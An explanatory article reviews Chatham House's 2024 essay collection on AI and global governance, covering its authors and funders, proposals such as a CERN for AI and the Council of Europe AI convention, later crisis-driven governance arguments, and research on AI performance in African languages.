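# Chatham House's 2024 essays on artificial intelligence and global governance

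## What is the collection, who wrote it and who paid for it?

*Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (2024), by Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, is a collection of nine essays on how governments, companies and the public could steer artificial intelligence (AI). Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published it on 7 June 2024. The ten contributors worked for research institutes, campaign groups, the Swiss government and Google, among others. Their proposals, which do not form a shared programme, range from a binding treaty to a state-owned AI company modelled on the BBC.

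Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, dates from 1920. It received a royal charter in 1926 and became a registered charity in 1962, according to Chatham House's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025). The institute publishes research, briefs officials and holds public and private events. Its members come from nearly 100 countries and elect its governing council, according to Chatham House's *Annual review 2023/24* (2024).

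In 2023 Chatham House asked the technology and policy specialists in its network which questions about AI they thought most important, and the essays try to answer some of them. Alex Krasodomski, who led the institute's research on public AI and on cooperation between states and technology companies, edited the collection, the first paper in a planned series. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* and asked how a crisis could lead to global coordination.

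The nine essays include Krasodomski's introduction, and the other eight are about particular proposals. Mira Lane and Stacey King wrote the last one together, so the nine essays have ten authors. The collection also has a foreword by Bronwen Maddox, Chatham House's director, and an unsigned summary.

| Essay | Author | Post in 2024 | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alex Krasodomski | Research lead, Chatham House Digital Society Initiative | New agreements, treaties and institutions (introduction) |
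| 2 | Elliot Jones | Senior researcher, Ada Lovelace Institute | An AI safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |
| 3 | Thomas Schneider | Director of international affairs, Swiss Federal Office of Communications | A binding treaty of general principles |
| 4 | Kathleen Siminyu | Machine learning fellow, Mozilla Foundation | AI built by local communities in their own languages |
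| 5 | Alek Tarkowski | Director of strategy, Open Future | Support for open-source AI, whose code and models others can reuse |
| 6 | Arthur Gwagwa | Research fellow, Utrecht University | Global rules that draw on the values of formerly colonised peoples |
| 7 | Brandon Jackson | Product innovation expert, Public AI Network | A publicly owned British AI Corporation |
| 8 | Micaela Mantegna | Affiliate, Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University | A test for which decisions to automate |
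| 9 | Mira Lane and Stacey King | Senior director, and director of trust strategy, Google | Joint rule-making by governments, companies and the public |

The posts come from the biographies at the back of the paper. For Gwagwa the institute's web page gives a different one, doctoral researcher.

### The moment of publication

The essays appeared seven months after the UK's AI Safety Summit of 1–2 November 2023, an early attempt to start an international discussion of AI safety. Before the summit, Chatham House brought AI and geopolitics experts together with the UK's science and technology ministry, and it says the government's goals for the summit reflected what they discussed. Jones reports that by June 2024 the UK, the US, Japan and Canada had set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.

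National rules on AI were diverging. The European Union had just approved its AI Act, a product safety law that puts its strictest requirements on high-risk uses of AI. The Act has no legal force outside the EU, and it fits poorly with how the US and China, where most of the leading AI laboratories are, tend to regulate. In the US, several cities had restricted facial recognition on their own. *AI Technologies and International Relations*, an article from August 2024, describes a "deluge" of initiatives from the EU, the African Union, the UN and others. Many states agreed that existing international law was not enough for AI, but they agreed much less about what form new governance should take.

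Part of that disagreement is about who gets to make the rules. In multilateral governance, states make them together, usually through a treaty or an intergovernmental body. Multi-stakeholder governance also gives companies, researchers and civil society a part in making them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute in Washington, expected many AI institutions to admit only sovereign states, and other arrangements to include corporations and civil society groups as well. In practice the two approaches mix. The Council of Europe treaty that Schneider describes is multilateral, since states drafted it and must ratify it, but companies, academics and campaigners commented on the drafts throughout. Both approaches have drawbacks, since a body of states alone excludes the firms that know the technology best, and a multi-stakeholder process lets firms help write the rules that will bind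 them.

### Maddox and Krasodomski on why states should act

Maddox's foreword to the essays opens with the 2023 summit, where Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, interviewed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, SpaceX and the social network X. She was struck that the elected leader of a G7 country was the one putting questions to a businessman. She links the scene to a claim by the theorist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that the world has become "technopolar", meaning that power now comes from control of computing capacity, algorithms and data as well as from capital and territory. Her best example is Ukraine's resistance in 2022–23, which relied on Musk's Starlink satellite internet. It was unclear who had the final say over where and when the service would work. Silicon Valley companies also set the norms on privacy and free expression for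 billions of users through their terms of service.

Maddox qualifies this with examples of the power states still have. Indian authorities shut down internet access to prevent unrest and increasingly shape what X censors. China has long tried to influence the internet's architecture and standards, and American export controls affect where firms develop advanced chips. In most of these cases, though, the state is blocking or redirecting what a company has made. Maddox writes that governments tend to engage with the newest technologies too late, or with too few good staff, for companies to see them as equals. She concludes, referring to the economist Mariana Mazzucato, that states must learn to build technology if they want to steer it.

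That last step is open to question, because a government short of expertise can also hire it. Jones mentions that the UK's AI Safety Institute had already recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The foreword contains no argument about whether a state needs its own AI products or only enough skilled staff and a legal right to inspect other people's.

In the introduction, Krasodomski argues that governance of technology usually comes after the fact, so decisions in company boardrooms often precede those of parliaments and carry more weight. Krasodomski finds current AI governance insufficient because it lacks incentives, resources, coordination and representation.

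The introduction gives little evidence for these four failings. It gives the most for poor representation, noting that access to the internet, affordable mobile services and investment in digital infrastructure remain very uneven, and that most countries have little influence over the technology their citizens use. Support for the other three is in the later essays. Jones and Schneider discuss coordination, and Jackson and Tarkowski discuss public money. Incentives get the least attention, mainly where Lane and King describe companies and governments racing one another.

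Krasodomski also thinks that democracies have retreated into the comfortable role of regulator. He sees a danger that authoritarian states will work out what state-backed AI looks like, while democracies miss the chance to improve their own public services with it. So the editor and the director both lean towards wanting governments to build AI as well as regulate it, which is useful context for Jackson's essay.

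### Money and interests

The acknowledgments credit Google Search's support for the institute's technology work with making the publication possible, but don't give the sum. Lane and King both worked at Google, where King developed strategies for responding to new regulation. In their essay, they ask governments and industry to start from existing laws, and they want companies to be able to share details of their training data without risking their intellectual property. Both requests suit a large developer, though Lane and King also argue that critical decisions should not be left to developers alone. The collection discloses their work at Google in the biographies but not in the essay itself.

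Schneider chaired the Council of Europe committee that negotiated the treaty he recommends. The editor discloses this in a note on the first page of his essay. The Council adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, three weeks before the essays came out. His account of the negotiations is therefore first-hand, but he is also presenting his own committee's work.

Other ties are less obvious. Jackson worked for the Public AI Network, a coalition that argues for public investment in AI, and in his essay he asks the British government to invest about £250 million. Krasodomski was a fellow of the same network, whose launch Chatham House had supported. Siminyu sat on committees of two African research organisations that she praises, the Deep Learning Indaba and the Masakhane Research Foundation. Tarkowski's employer campaigns for openness. Gwagwa and Mantegna belonged to Chatham House's own Responsible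 AI Taskforce. Such ties are common because people tend to write about what they work on, but they make the collection closer to informed advocacy than to an independent assessment of the options.

Technology companies also support the institute more widely. Its annual review for 2023/24 lists Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its research supporters, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Huawei among its major corporate members. The institute's income was £21.2 million in the year to March 2024. Companies of all kinds gave 15 per cent of this as research funding and another 10 per cent in membership fees. Private foundations gave 23 per cent, foreign governments and international organisations 16 per cent, and UK government departments 13 per cent.

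That last figure seems to conflict with the statement in Chatham House's *Our funding* that the institute receives no subsidy from the UK government or any other source. The statement probably means that the institute gets no general grant and that departments pay for particular research. In the financial year to March 2025, when the essays came out, its top institutional funders were the Open Society Foundation, the British and Canadian foreign ministries and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation. Chatham House names no technology company among them.

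The essays themselves are the best evidence that Google's funding did not suppress criticism. Tarkowski names Google among the firms that no longer share their innovations, and complains that a DeepMind paper on the risks of language models mentions the concentration of power only indirectly. Siminyu warns that a technology giant could take the data of small communities and sell it back to them. Gwagwa treats American and Chinese AI alike as a possible new colonialism, and Jackson wants a public competitor to the big laboratories. Anonymous peer reviewers also read the paper, although their reports are not public. None of this can show whether the funding affected the choice of questions and authors, because such influence would leave no trace in the text.

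Chatham House states that it "does not express opinions of its own" and that the authors are responsible for theirs. This is a reason to attribute each view to its author, which the paper's opening pages do not always do. The unsigned summary presents eight arguments as if one author had made them all. Krasodomski gives a CERN-like institution as an example of what AI governance "will need", but Jones, who wrote the essay about it, warns that such a laboratory might be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

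### Who is missing

Krasodomski lists voices from Africa, Europe, Latin America, the UK and the US. There are none from Asia, which is a serious gap in essays on global governance. The collection discusses China and India without a Chinese or Indian author to confirm or dispute what is said. Krasodomski names China, with the US, as the largest investor in AI development. Maddox cites China and India as states that push back against technology firms, and Gwagwa writes that Chinese systems advance social control.

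The collection relies on three people to represent Africa and Latin America, and each had a post or affiliation with a European or American institution in 2024. Gwagwa was at a Dutch university. Siminyu, who worked on speech recognition for Kiswahili, was at an American foundation. Mantegna, the lead drafter of the ethics chapter in Argentina's national AI plan, was an affiliate at Harvard. Of the companies that build the most advanced models, only Google has authors in the collection.

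### Reception

The only substantial response found from outside the institute is *Chatham House releases Nine Essays on Achieving Responsible AI* (2024), a summary by techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. techUK advises readers to approach the proposals critically and calls the feasibility of a CERN-style laboratory a matter of debate, but it does not argue with any essay in detail. Chatham House lists techUK among its research supporters.

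Otherwise, the paper appears in the catalogues of Analysis & Policy Observatory, European Sources Online and Smart Thinking, which reprint the institute's abstract without comment. A title search of two research databases, one for preprints and one for medicine, found no paper that cites it. Neither database covers international relations journals well, so citations may exist there.

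## What international bodies and rules do the authors propose?

Elliot Jones's essay is about a "CERN for AI", an international, publicly funded centre for AI research that academics and policymakers had been calling for for some years. techUK questioned whether it was feasible, and Jones has doubts too. He sets out what its supporters hope to gain, spends longer on what could go wrong, and ends by asking for more research. Two other essays in the collection by Krasodomski and colleagues are also mainly about cooperation across borders. Thomas Schneider writes about a treaty, and Mira Lane and Stacey King write about shared rule-making.

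### Jones on a CERN for AI

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the Franco-Swiss border, in 1954 under the auspices of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. Niels Bohr and other physicists had lobbied for it after the Second World War. When Jones wrote, 22 European states and Israel funded the laboratory. Their money mainly buys equipment that no single country could afford. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build its best-known machine, the Large Hadron Collider, over a decade.

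Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council, one representing its government and one representing its scientists. Each state has one vote, and the council decides by simple majority, so no member can dominate. CERN's founding convention also gives it legal immunities and direct contributions from governments. Jones thinks this makes CERN better protected from political pressure than any national laboratory. But the protection has limits, as the council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

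An AI version would need data centres, specialised chips and people to manage relations with governments and companies. To study the most advanced models, it would also need access to them, their training data and details of their design. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Jones is unsure how much such promises mean unless the law backs them.

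The main argument for the laboratory is that it could supply public goods that companies have little reason to pay for, such as tests of model robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful biases. It could also compare models from several companies, which no company can do alone, and researchers from countries with little computing power could take part. Jones cites Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, who argued that an international laboratory could do research in a controlled setting without a profit motive. Holger Hoos, a professor who supports the idea, expects it to be a "beacon" for talent from around the world. Jones adds that it could give researchers an alternative to a career at a large technology company.

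CERN is a better precedent for how to fund and govern the proposed AI laboratory than for the work the laboratory would do. CERN has concentrated on fundamental science and has done little on standards or benchmarks, which would be among the laboratory's main products.

Jones's first worry is cost. Large scientific projects often run late and over budget, and AI chips were scarce in 2024. He notes that a data centre, unlike a particle accelerator, can be expanded module by module. The gap between public and private spending has become very wide. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years in 2023, while industry estimates from December 2025, cited by Wilkinson and colleagues, put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion.

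A more serious problem is that the laboratory would depend on companies for information. CERN owns its collider, but a laboratory devoted to safety would probably not own the most capable models and would learn about new dangers only when companies chose to disclose them. AI developers had no legal duty to share safety information like the one aerospace firms have. Good researchers might also avoid a laboratory that lagged behind the companies. Some of the best safety work may have to happen inside the companies, next to the people building the systems, and moving safety researchers out would leave fewer of them there to notice problems early.

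This dependence increases the risk of capture, in which the companies come to steer the body that examines them. Jones suggests CERN's broad membership as a defence. Giving each state one vote protects against a dominant state, but it is much less clear how it would protect against companies that hold information every member needs.

Access also creates a security risk. Researchers might have to copy a model to test it properly, and the copy could spread before they finished. Jones thinks this matters less for interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, because older models may be good enough for it. He adds that many harms appear only when people use a system for a particular purpose, so a laboratory that examined only the models would miss them.

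The US and China are rivals in AI, and Jones considers it harder to found an international body now than after the Second World War. Wilkinson and colleagues go further, writing that the US has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or to training processes. The laboratory would need much the same access. Without China as a member, it could study Chinese models only as far as their developers published them.

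Jones concludes that a CERN for AI is a credible way to do some kinds of safety research, alongside national laws, treaties and certification bodies. He also suggests that there may be better models, and names the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets aviation standards; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research. He doesn't say which of these functions AI most needs, so his alternatives are less developed than the proposal he criticises.

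In March 2026, the CERN for AI was still only a proposal backed by some experts, while the national AI safety institutes had made more progress. In 2024, Jones reported that the institutes were signing bilateral agreements and hoped to form a network. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, that network now exists, its members collaborate on benchmarks and testing, and their agreements with leading developers give them access that other public bodies lack. The institutes therefore already do part of what Jones's laboratory would do, but without a common budget or governing council. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

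### Schneider on regulating uses

The institutes test models, but Schneider wants most rules to apply to how people use them. He compares AI to the internal combustion engine. Countries regulate the machines that engines power, the people who operate them, and the fuel and roads they need, but none has a single "engine law". The rules vary by use and place, and some uses need more international agreement than others. Air traffic rules, for example, are far more uniform than road traffic rules. He thinks AI needs rules that are at least as varied, based on the risk of each use in its context.

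Schneider admits that the analogy is far from perfect. Anyone can copy an AI system and send it across a border almost instantly, the system can change as it learns, and its makers may not understand how it reaches a result. The same system can also serve many purposes. This last difference seems to weaken the analogy most, because a fault in one widely used model can appear in thousands of products at once, and fixing it at the source may be easier than regulating every product. The EU's AI Act, as Schneider describes it, has safeguards for some general-purpose systems themselves as well as for high-risk uses.

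Schneider recommends the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general principles and leaves the detail to national law or later agreements. Schneider cites as precedents the Council's conventions on data protection (1981) and cybercrime (2001), which he says around 100 states, many of them outside Europe, now use to cooperate.

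A preparatory committee studied the idea from 2019 to 2021, and Schneider's committee then negotiated for 19 months before agreeing a draft in March 2024. Ten non-European states took part: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the US and Uruguay. A subgroup of states that might join wrote the articles, since their parliaments would have to approve the result. Companies, academics and campaigners could propose changes before and after each drafting meeting but did not take part in the drafting.

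The hardest arguments were about private companies. Some European governments and campaigners wanted firm rules for the private sector in important countries outside Europe. Schneider replies that Europe cannot simply export a system built around its own human rights convention and its court in Strasbourg. To attract more members, the negotiators made the treaty more flexible. It creates no new human rights and lets each country meet its obligations through its own laws, but members must report periodically on what they have done.

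Schneider knows that principles alone will not keep up with the technology. He wants governments to update rules in small, frequent steps, the way developers release new versions of software, and suggests they may even need AI to help write the rules. He does not discuss how this would fit with parliamentary approval, which is slow partly because it gives opponents time to object.

### What has become of the convention

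The treaty's wording on companies is as flexible as Schneider says. Article 3 requires every party to address the risks from private companies' use of AI, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, includes three declarations on this choice. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other, unspecified measures. No other signatory had declared a choice by late October 2026.

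Ten parties, including the EU, the UK, the US and Israel, signed the treaty on the first day, 5 September 2024. At the time, Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported criticism that the treaty lacked enforcement mechanisms and created loopholes. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, Switzerland in March and Uruguay in September. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the total to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

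Signing the convention only states an intention, and a party has to ratify it before it can be bound. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026), and in late October the Treaty Database still showed no other ratification. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention enters into force three months or slightly more after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member of the Council, so it does not count towards the three. The convention is therefore not in force in December 2026, and even four quick ratifications after late October could not have brought it into force before February 2027.

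The bargain that Schneider describes has achieved little so far. Five of the ten non-European negotiators have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the US and Uruguay. No African state has signed, nor have China or India. In another of the essays, Arthur Gwagwa objects to Europe's rules becoming Africa's. The US signature may have little effect, because the US has since withdrawn from several international agreements and, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, prefers to shield its AI industry from regulation. The only party to ratify already had a detailed AI law of its own. The treaty does not yet bind anyone, but treaties that need parliamentary approval often take years, so it is too early to call this one a failure.

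### The United Nations

No essay in the collection is about the UN, and its agencies and related bodies appear only in passing. Jones mentions UNESCO as CERN's original sponsor, and the IAEA, ICAO and IPCC as possible models. Schneider lists UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology, among the organisations that had written non-binding guidance on AI. Krasodomski cites ITU figures on internet access. In a footnote, Micaela Mantegna criticises a UN press conference with humanoid robots, one of which the UN Development Programme had named its first Innovation Champion in 2017.

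In 2025 the UN General Assembly set out how two new bodies would work: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Wilkinson and colleagues call these considerable efforts but expect little enforcement from them. They think the UN generally cannot override governments on technology and lacks the speed and technical staff to keep up, and that spending cuts are making this worse. Because the UN usually decides by consensus, its texts also tend to include only what the most reluctant member will accept. They see more modest uses for the two bodies. Governments could use the Dialogue to discuss draft agreements informally, and the Panel could review what went wrong after an AI emergency.

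### Lane and King on shared rule-making

Lane and King, who both worked at Google, put less weight on new institutions. They fear that races among companies and among governments will weaken the trust that cooperation needs. They propose starting with what already exists, from privacy and competition law to standards bodies and open-source communities. Next, regulators and technical standards bodies should look for gaps together and check whether proposed rules would work in practice. The third step is to widen access to computing power, public datasets and expertise so that academics and charities can contribute. Governments could share test environments, and companies need neutral forums to develop watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated content.

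Most of this is sensible, and the second step could prevent some badly written rules. But Lane and King blame competition for the lack of cooperation, then propose steps that depend on competitors cooperating. They do not say who would convene the parties, who would pay for the computing power, or what would happen when a company's interests conflict with the public's.

### Waiting for a crisis

In 2024 Krasodomski wrote that AI governance would need new treaties and institutions, including one like CERN. By March 2026 he and his co-authors thought binding cooperation on the most advanced AI was nearly impossible under present conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may come only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse caused by AI, the misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over a system. They do not want a crisis, and they describe their approach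 as second-best.

A crisis, in their account, makes doing nothing worse than cooperating. It also briefly concentrates authority, so fewer people can block a decision. Whether lasting rules follow depends on whether people see the event as a shared threat, whether somebody has legitimate authority to act, whether institutions exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main players' interests are close enough to sustain the change.

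The authors test this on three cases, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 fits best. It hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how the damage spread, and the central banks and finance ministries that led the response already existed. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, governments created the Financial Stability Board, and new international rules, Basel III, made banks hold more capital. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the remedies.

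The WannaCry attack of May 2017 had a smaller effect. This malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A researcher stopped its spread by buying a domain name. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies, but the authors concede that the attack produced very little internationally. It helped to clarify UN norms on state behaviour, which dated from 2015.

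Covid-19 was worse than either, but they judge that it led to few or no lasting international institutions. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything, governments argued about the origin of the virus, and many people distrusted the experts. The Pandemic Agreement that followed leaves key points, such as fair access to vaccines, either non-binding or unaddressed.

Only one of the three cases led to strong new international rules, and it did so largely through existing institutions. The paper's other example, the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, followed the same pattern, with states negotiating nuclear safety conventions through the IAEA. This is good evidence that preparation matters, but weaker evidence that a crisis is necessary, and one of the paper's own examples suggests otherwise. Negotiators had a draft ready for years before countries agreed in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons,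 a group of industrial gases, and the paper names no crisis that prompted the agreement.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare now by drafting treaties that they can adopt quickly, agreeing in advance on which risks are unacceptable, and setting up emergency hotlines like the one between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. They say developers should build in ways to shut their systems down. They also propose that the safety institutes get formal powers and money for emergencies, and that the institutes' network host teams of experts who can respond across borders.

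The authors consider a CERN for AI but decide against it for now. They write that a formal international organisation may be feasible one day, but that in the present political climate it is better to enlarge a network that already has the experts and the agreements with companies. They compare the two as ways to handle emergencies, which doesn't show whether a shared laboratory would be worth having for the slower research Jones has in mind. They would begin with countries that already trust one another, such as the members of the EU, the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Such a group could act quickly, but it would not include China, so an emergency that began in a Chinese laboratory would have to be handled through the hotlines.

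## What do the authors say about Africa and the Global South?

Wilkinson and colleagues would begin emergency cooperation with the EU, the G7 and the Five Eyes, none of which has an African member. The collection by Krasodomski and colleagues includes two essays about people whom such groups leave out. Kathleen Siminyu writes about who builds AI and who owns the data behind it, and Arthur Gwagwa writes about whose values it reflects. Both take most of their examples from Africa, although the Global South also includes Latin America and much of Asia.

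### Siminyu on language

Siminyu begins with social media, which companies built in one place and then released everywhere. She links violence in some countries to the companies' failure to invest in oversight there. She warns that if AI develops in the same way, rules for a "global" product may be poorly suited to societies its makers do not know, and Western products may displace the ones those societies build for themselves.

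Her main example is language. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it English. A language is low-resource when it has too little usable text or speech to train reliable systems. More than 12 million South Africans speak Zulu and more than 70 million West Africans speak Hausa, but both are low-resource because so little of either appears on websites and in books, according to African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026).

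The text that does exist may be worthless. Siminyu cites a 2022 audit by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues of text gathered automatically from the web, which she says found the data for at least 15 languages totally deficient. She warns that a tool trained on such data may produce gibberish that only resembles the language.

Her evidence on performance comes from Lelapa AI, a South African company. In February 2023, Abbott, Dossou and Mbuya tested translation between English and Zulu in *Comparing Africa-centric Models to OpenAI's GPT3.5*. They used the BLEU score, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a machine translation shares with a human one. They could not yet test ChatGPT automatically, so they used GPT-3.5, a closely related model without the training in dialogue. It scored very close to zero in both directions, while M2M100, a model made for translation,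 scored 21.2 into Zulu and 38.0 into English. GPT-3.5 translated one Zulu sentence about Tanzania's energy laws as a statement about South Africa's membership of international bodies.

Siminyu takes the test as evidence that teams of native speakers build better models, but it only partly supports that claim. M2M100, which won one task, is a specialised model but, as Abbott and colleagues say, not specific to Africa. In the other task, finding names and dates in Zulu text, GPT-3.5 scored 87 and three models made for African languages scored between 86.3 and 91.5, a smaller difference than Siminyu's "significantly better" suggests. AfroLM's result may be the most impressive, since it came within a point of GPT-3.5 with about 1/700 as many weights. Lelapa builds specialised models, so it had an interest in the outcome. Jade Abbott told the South African news site TechCentral in 2024 that the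 company designs each model for one field, such as finance or agriculture, because there is too little data for a general one.

### What later tests found

Language models still perform worse in African languages than in English, though the gap has narrowed since 2023. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) compiled results for 14 African languages on seven tasks, including mathematics, reading and translation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages, while Google's Gemma 3, whose weights are public, averaged 79.5 and 52.6. *AfrIFact* (2026), also led by Azime and Alabi, tested fact-checking with more than 18,000 claims in ten African languages and English. It found that language models could not yet check claims reliably in the African languages.

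Results vary a good deal by task and language. In *Afri-MCQA* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered written questions about African cultures about as well in African languages as in English. *Nsanku* (2026) tested 19 models on translating Ghanaian languages, and the best averaged only 26.88. Swahili usually ranks near the top and Wolof near the bottom. Azime and colleagues found that performance tends to rise with the amount of text available, though they caution that 14 languages is a small sample. African languages make up less than 0.5 per cent of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text, compared with 13.3 per cent for Russian. Most of Africa's more than 2,000 languages do not appear in any of these tests.

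Two research teams provide most of the recent evidence on whether small local models still beat large general ones. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave existing open models further training on text in 20 African languages. In *AfriScience-MT*, Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues (2026) had professionals translate summaries of scientific papers into six African languages, then compared how well AI systems did the same job. Abbott, who worked on the 2023 test, co-authored *AfriScience-MT*.

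| Test | General model | Specialised or adapted model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu to English, 2023 | GPT-3.5: about 0 | M2M100: 38.0 | Abbott and colleagues |
| Names and dates in Zulu, 2023 | GPT-3.5: 87 | AfroXLMR-Large: 91.5 | Abbott and colleagues |
| Seven tasks, 14 African languages | GPT-4.1: 67.0 | Lugha-Llama: 21.0 | Azime and colleagues |
| Seven tasks, 20 African languages | Gemma 3 27B: 60.7 | AfriqueQwen-14B: 63.6 | Yu and colleagues |
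| Scientific translation, six African languages | GPT-5.4: 68.3 | NLLB-1.3B: 67.3 | Abdulmumin and colleagues |

The rows use different scales, so only the scores within a row are comparable. Specialised models won both contests in 2023 and kept an advantage for some time. In *AfroBench* (2023), a set of tests in 64 African languages that has since been updated, general models such as GPT-4o still trailed models with extra training for each task. Now the best commercial models usually beat models adapted to African languages. Two of the smaller AfriqueLLM models scored only 48.8 and 43.3 in the translation test, but they were at a disadvantage because their makers had not trained them to follow instructions. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) found that models adapted to African languages did worse as language tutors than the general models they were built on, and suggests a mismatch in the training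 data as a cause.

NLLB, a small model from Meta, translates into Zulu about as well as GPT-5.4. It scored 66.0, against 66.2 for GPT-5.4 with ten sample translations in its prompt and 63.2 without them. AfriqueQwen-14B beat a general model almost twice its size. A mainly Canadian team adapted it from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, partly with text that GPT-4.1 had translated. Small, specialised models can therefore still be a good choice, but they are not necessarily local.

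Another result from Yu and colleagues supports Siminyu's argument more strongly. Languages they left out of the extra training gained almost nothing from it. When they added 30 more languages, the average score for the new languages they could test rose from 32.0 to 48.6. Somebody has to collect text in each language, and its speakers are well placed to do so.

Siminyu also argues that a risk assessment made for Britain or the US should not be used for Bangladesh or Kenya. Later research supports her. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested filters meant to block harmful content and found that they scored highest in English, so English tests overstate how well they work in other languages. Developers also use machine translation to make safety tests, and Azime and colleagues point out that poor translation can cause these tests to miss faults.

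### Local problems and local data

Siminyu's other concern is control, which better scores from a foreign company would not address. Communities that build their own tools can choose which problems to work on. Her example is leishmaniasis, a disease of poor people, most common in Brazil, East Africa and India, whose existing treatment was long, painful and sometimes toxic. In 2021 the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning organisation, set it as a challenge. More than 350 volunteers took part, building models to look for promising drugs, and several of the drugs went to the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative for evaluation. Siminyu does not report the results, so the challenge shows that volunteers will work on a neglected problem but not yet that they have found a treatment.

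Control also depends on who may use the data. Te Hiku Media, a collectively owned charity in New Zealand, began gathering recordings and text in te reo Māori, the Māori language, which British colonial policy had put at risk of extinction. It feared that foreign companies would take the data and sell products made from it back to the Māori, so it wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence, which allows access only in ways that respect Māori customs, protocols and values.

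Siminyu recommends such licences but does not discuss enforcement. To enforce one, a small organisation would have to find out that a company had used its data, which is difficult when developers keep their training data secret, and then pay for a legal case. Restrictions can also keep out researchers whom the community would welcome. The makers of *AfrIFact* and *AfriScience-MT*, many of them African, chose to release their data publicly. The local AI sector is also not fully independent of large companies. Siminyu's examples include Google DeepMind scholarships at universities in South Africa and Uganda.

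### Gwagwa on values

Gwagwa argues that AI is never neutral. A model trained on most of the internet absorbs the prejudices found there, and people then rely on the model for answers and decisions. He says American systems stress individual autonomy and turn social relationships into commodities, while Chinese systems promote social control. Countries that import either kind also import its values. He compares this to colonial administrations' attempts to suppress African languages in the 20th century.

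Some attempts at independence have only replaced one foreign supplier with another. Senegal moved government data to domestic servers, but the national data centre it opened in 2021 was Chinese-built. Gwagwa also accuses China of collecting biometric data from Africans because its laboratories need pictures of black faces to train their algorithms.

Europe exports less technology but more regulation. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the adoption of EU rules outside the EU by firms and states that want access to its market. Gwagwa does not expect anyone to force the AI Act on African states, but he thinks they may comply to trade. He considers this paternalistic, because rules that stress privacy and individual autonomy could replace choices based on community and the fair distribution of social goods.

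The evidence for these steps is uneven. The tests of African languages show that a system can serve some people much worse than others, but not that it spreads individualism or obedience. Gwagwa draws his contrast between the US and China "in very simple terms" and names no AI product whose answers spread either value.

Gwagwa's remedy is an "overlapping consensus", a phrase he takes from a 2023 article in *Nature* but which the American philosopher John Rawls made well known. Rawls argued that citizens of a democracy who disagree deeply about religion and morality could still live under shared institutions if they accepted the same political principles for different reasons. For example, a believer may defend freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because the state should not interfere in belief.

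Gwagwa changes Rawls's idea by deciding beforehand whose values should count for most. He wants the consensus to take its values substantially from the Global South and Europe, and wants communities with a history of oppression to lead the debate. In Rawls's version, every group can accept the principles because they don't come from any group's worldview. Gwagwa could defend his change as redress for people who had no say in earlier rules, but the US and China would then need some other reason to agree to rules that would have to restrain their companies.

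### Can ubuntu speak for a continent?

Gwagwa wants ubuntu to inform the consensus. The word comes from southern African languages such as Zulu and means that people become fully human through their relations with others. Gwagwa associates it with harmony, consensus, collective action and the common good. He complains that ethicists have ignored it when debating whether humans have duties to robots, but he does not explain what it implies about such duties. He also does not derive any rules from it on matters such as privacy or automated decisions.

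Africa has 54 countries, and Gwagwa gives no evidence that people in Cairo or Dakar share the southern African ideal of ubuntu. Presenting one region's values as a whole continent's is close to what he accuses Europe of doing. His more modest wording, that AI should be "partly informed" by ubuntu, mostly avoids this problem because it leaves room for other African traditions.

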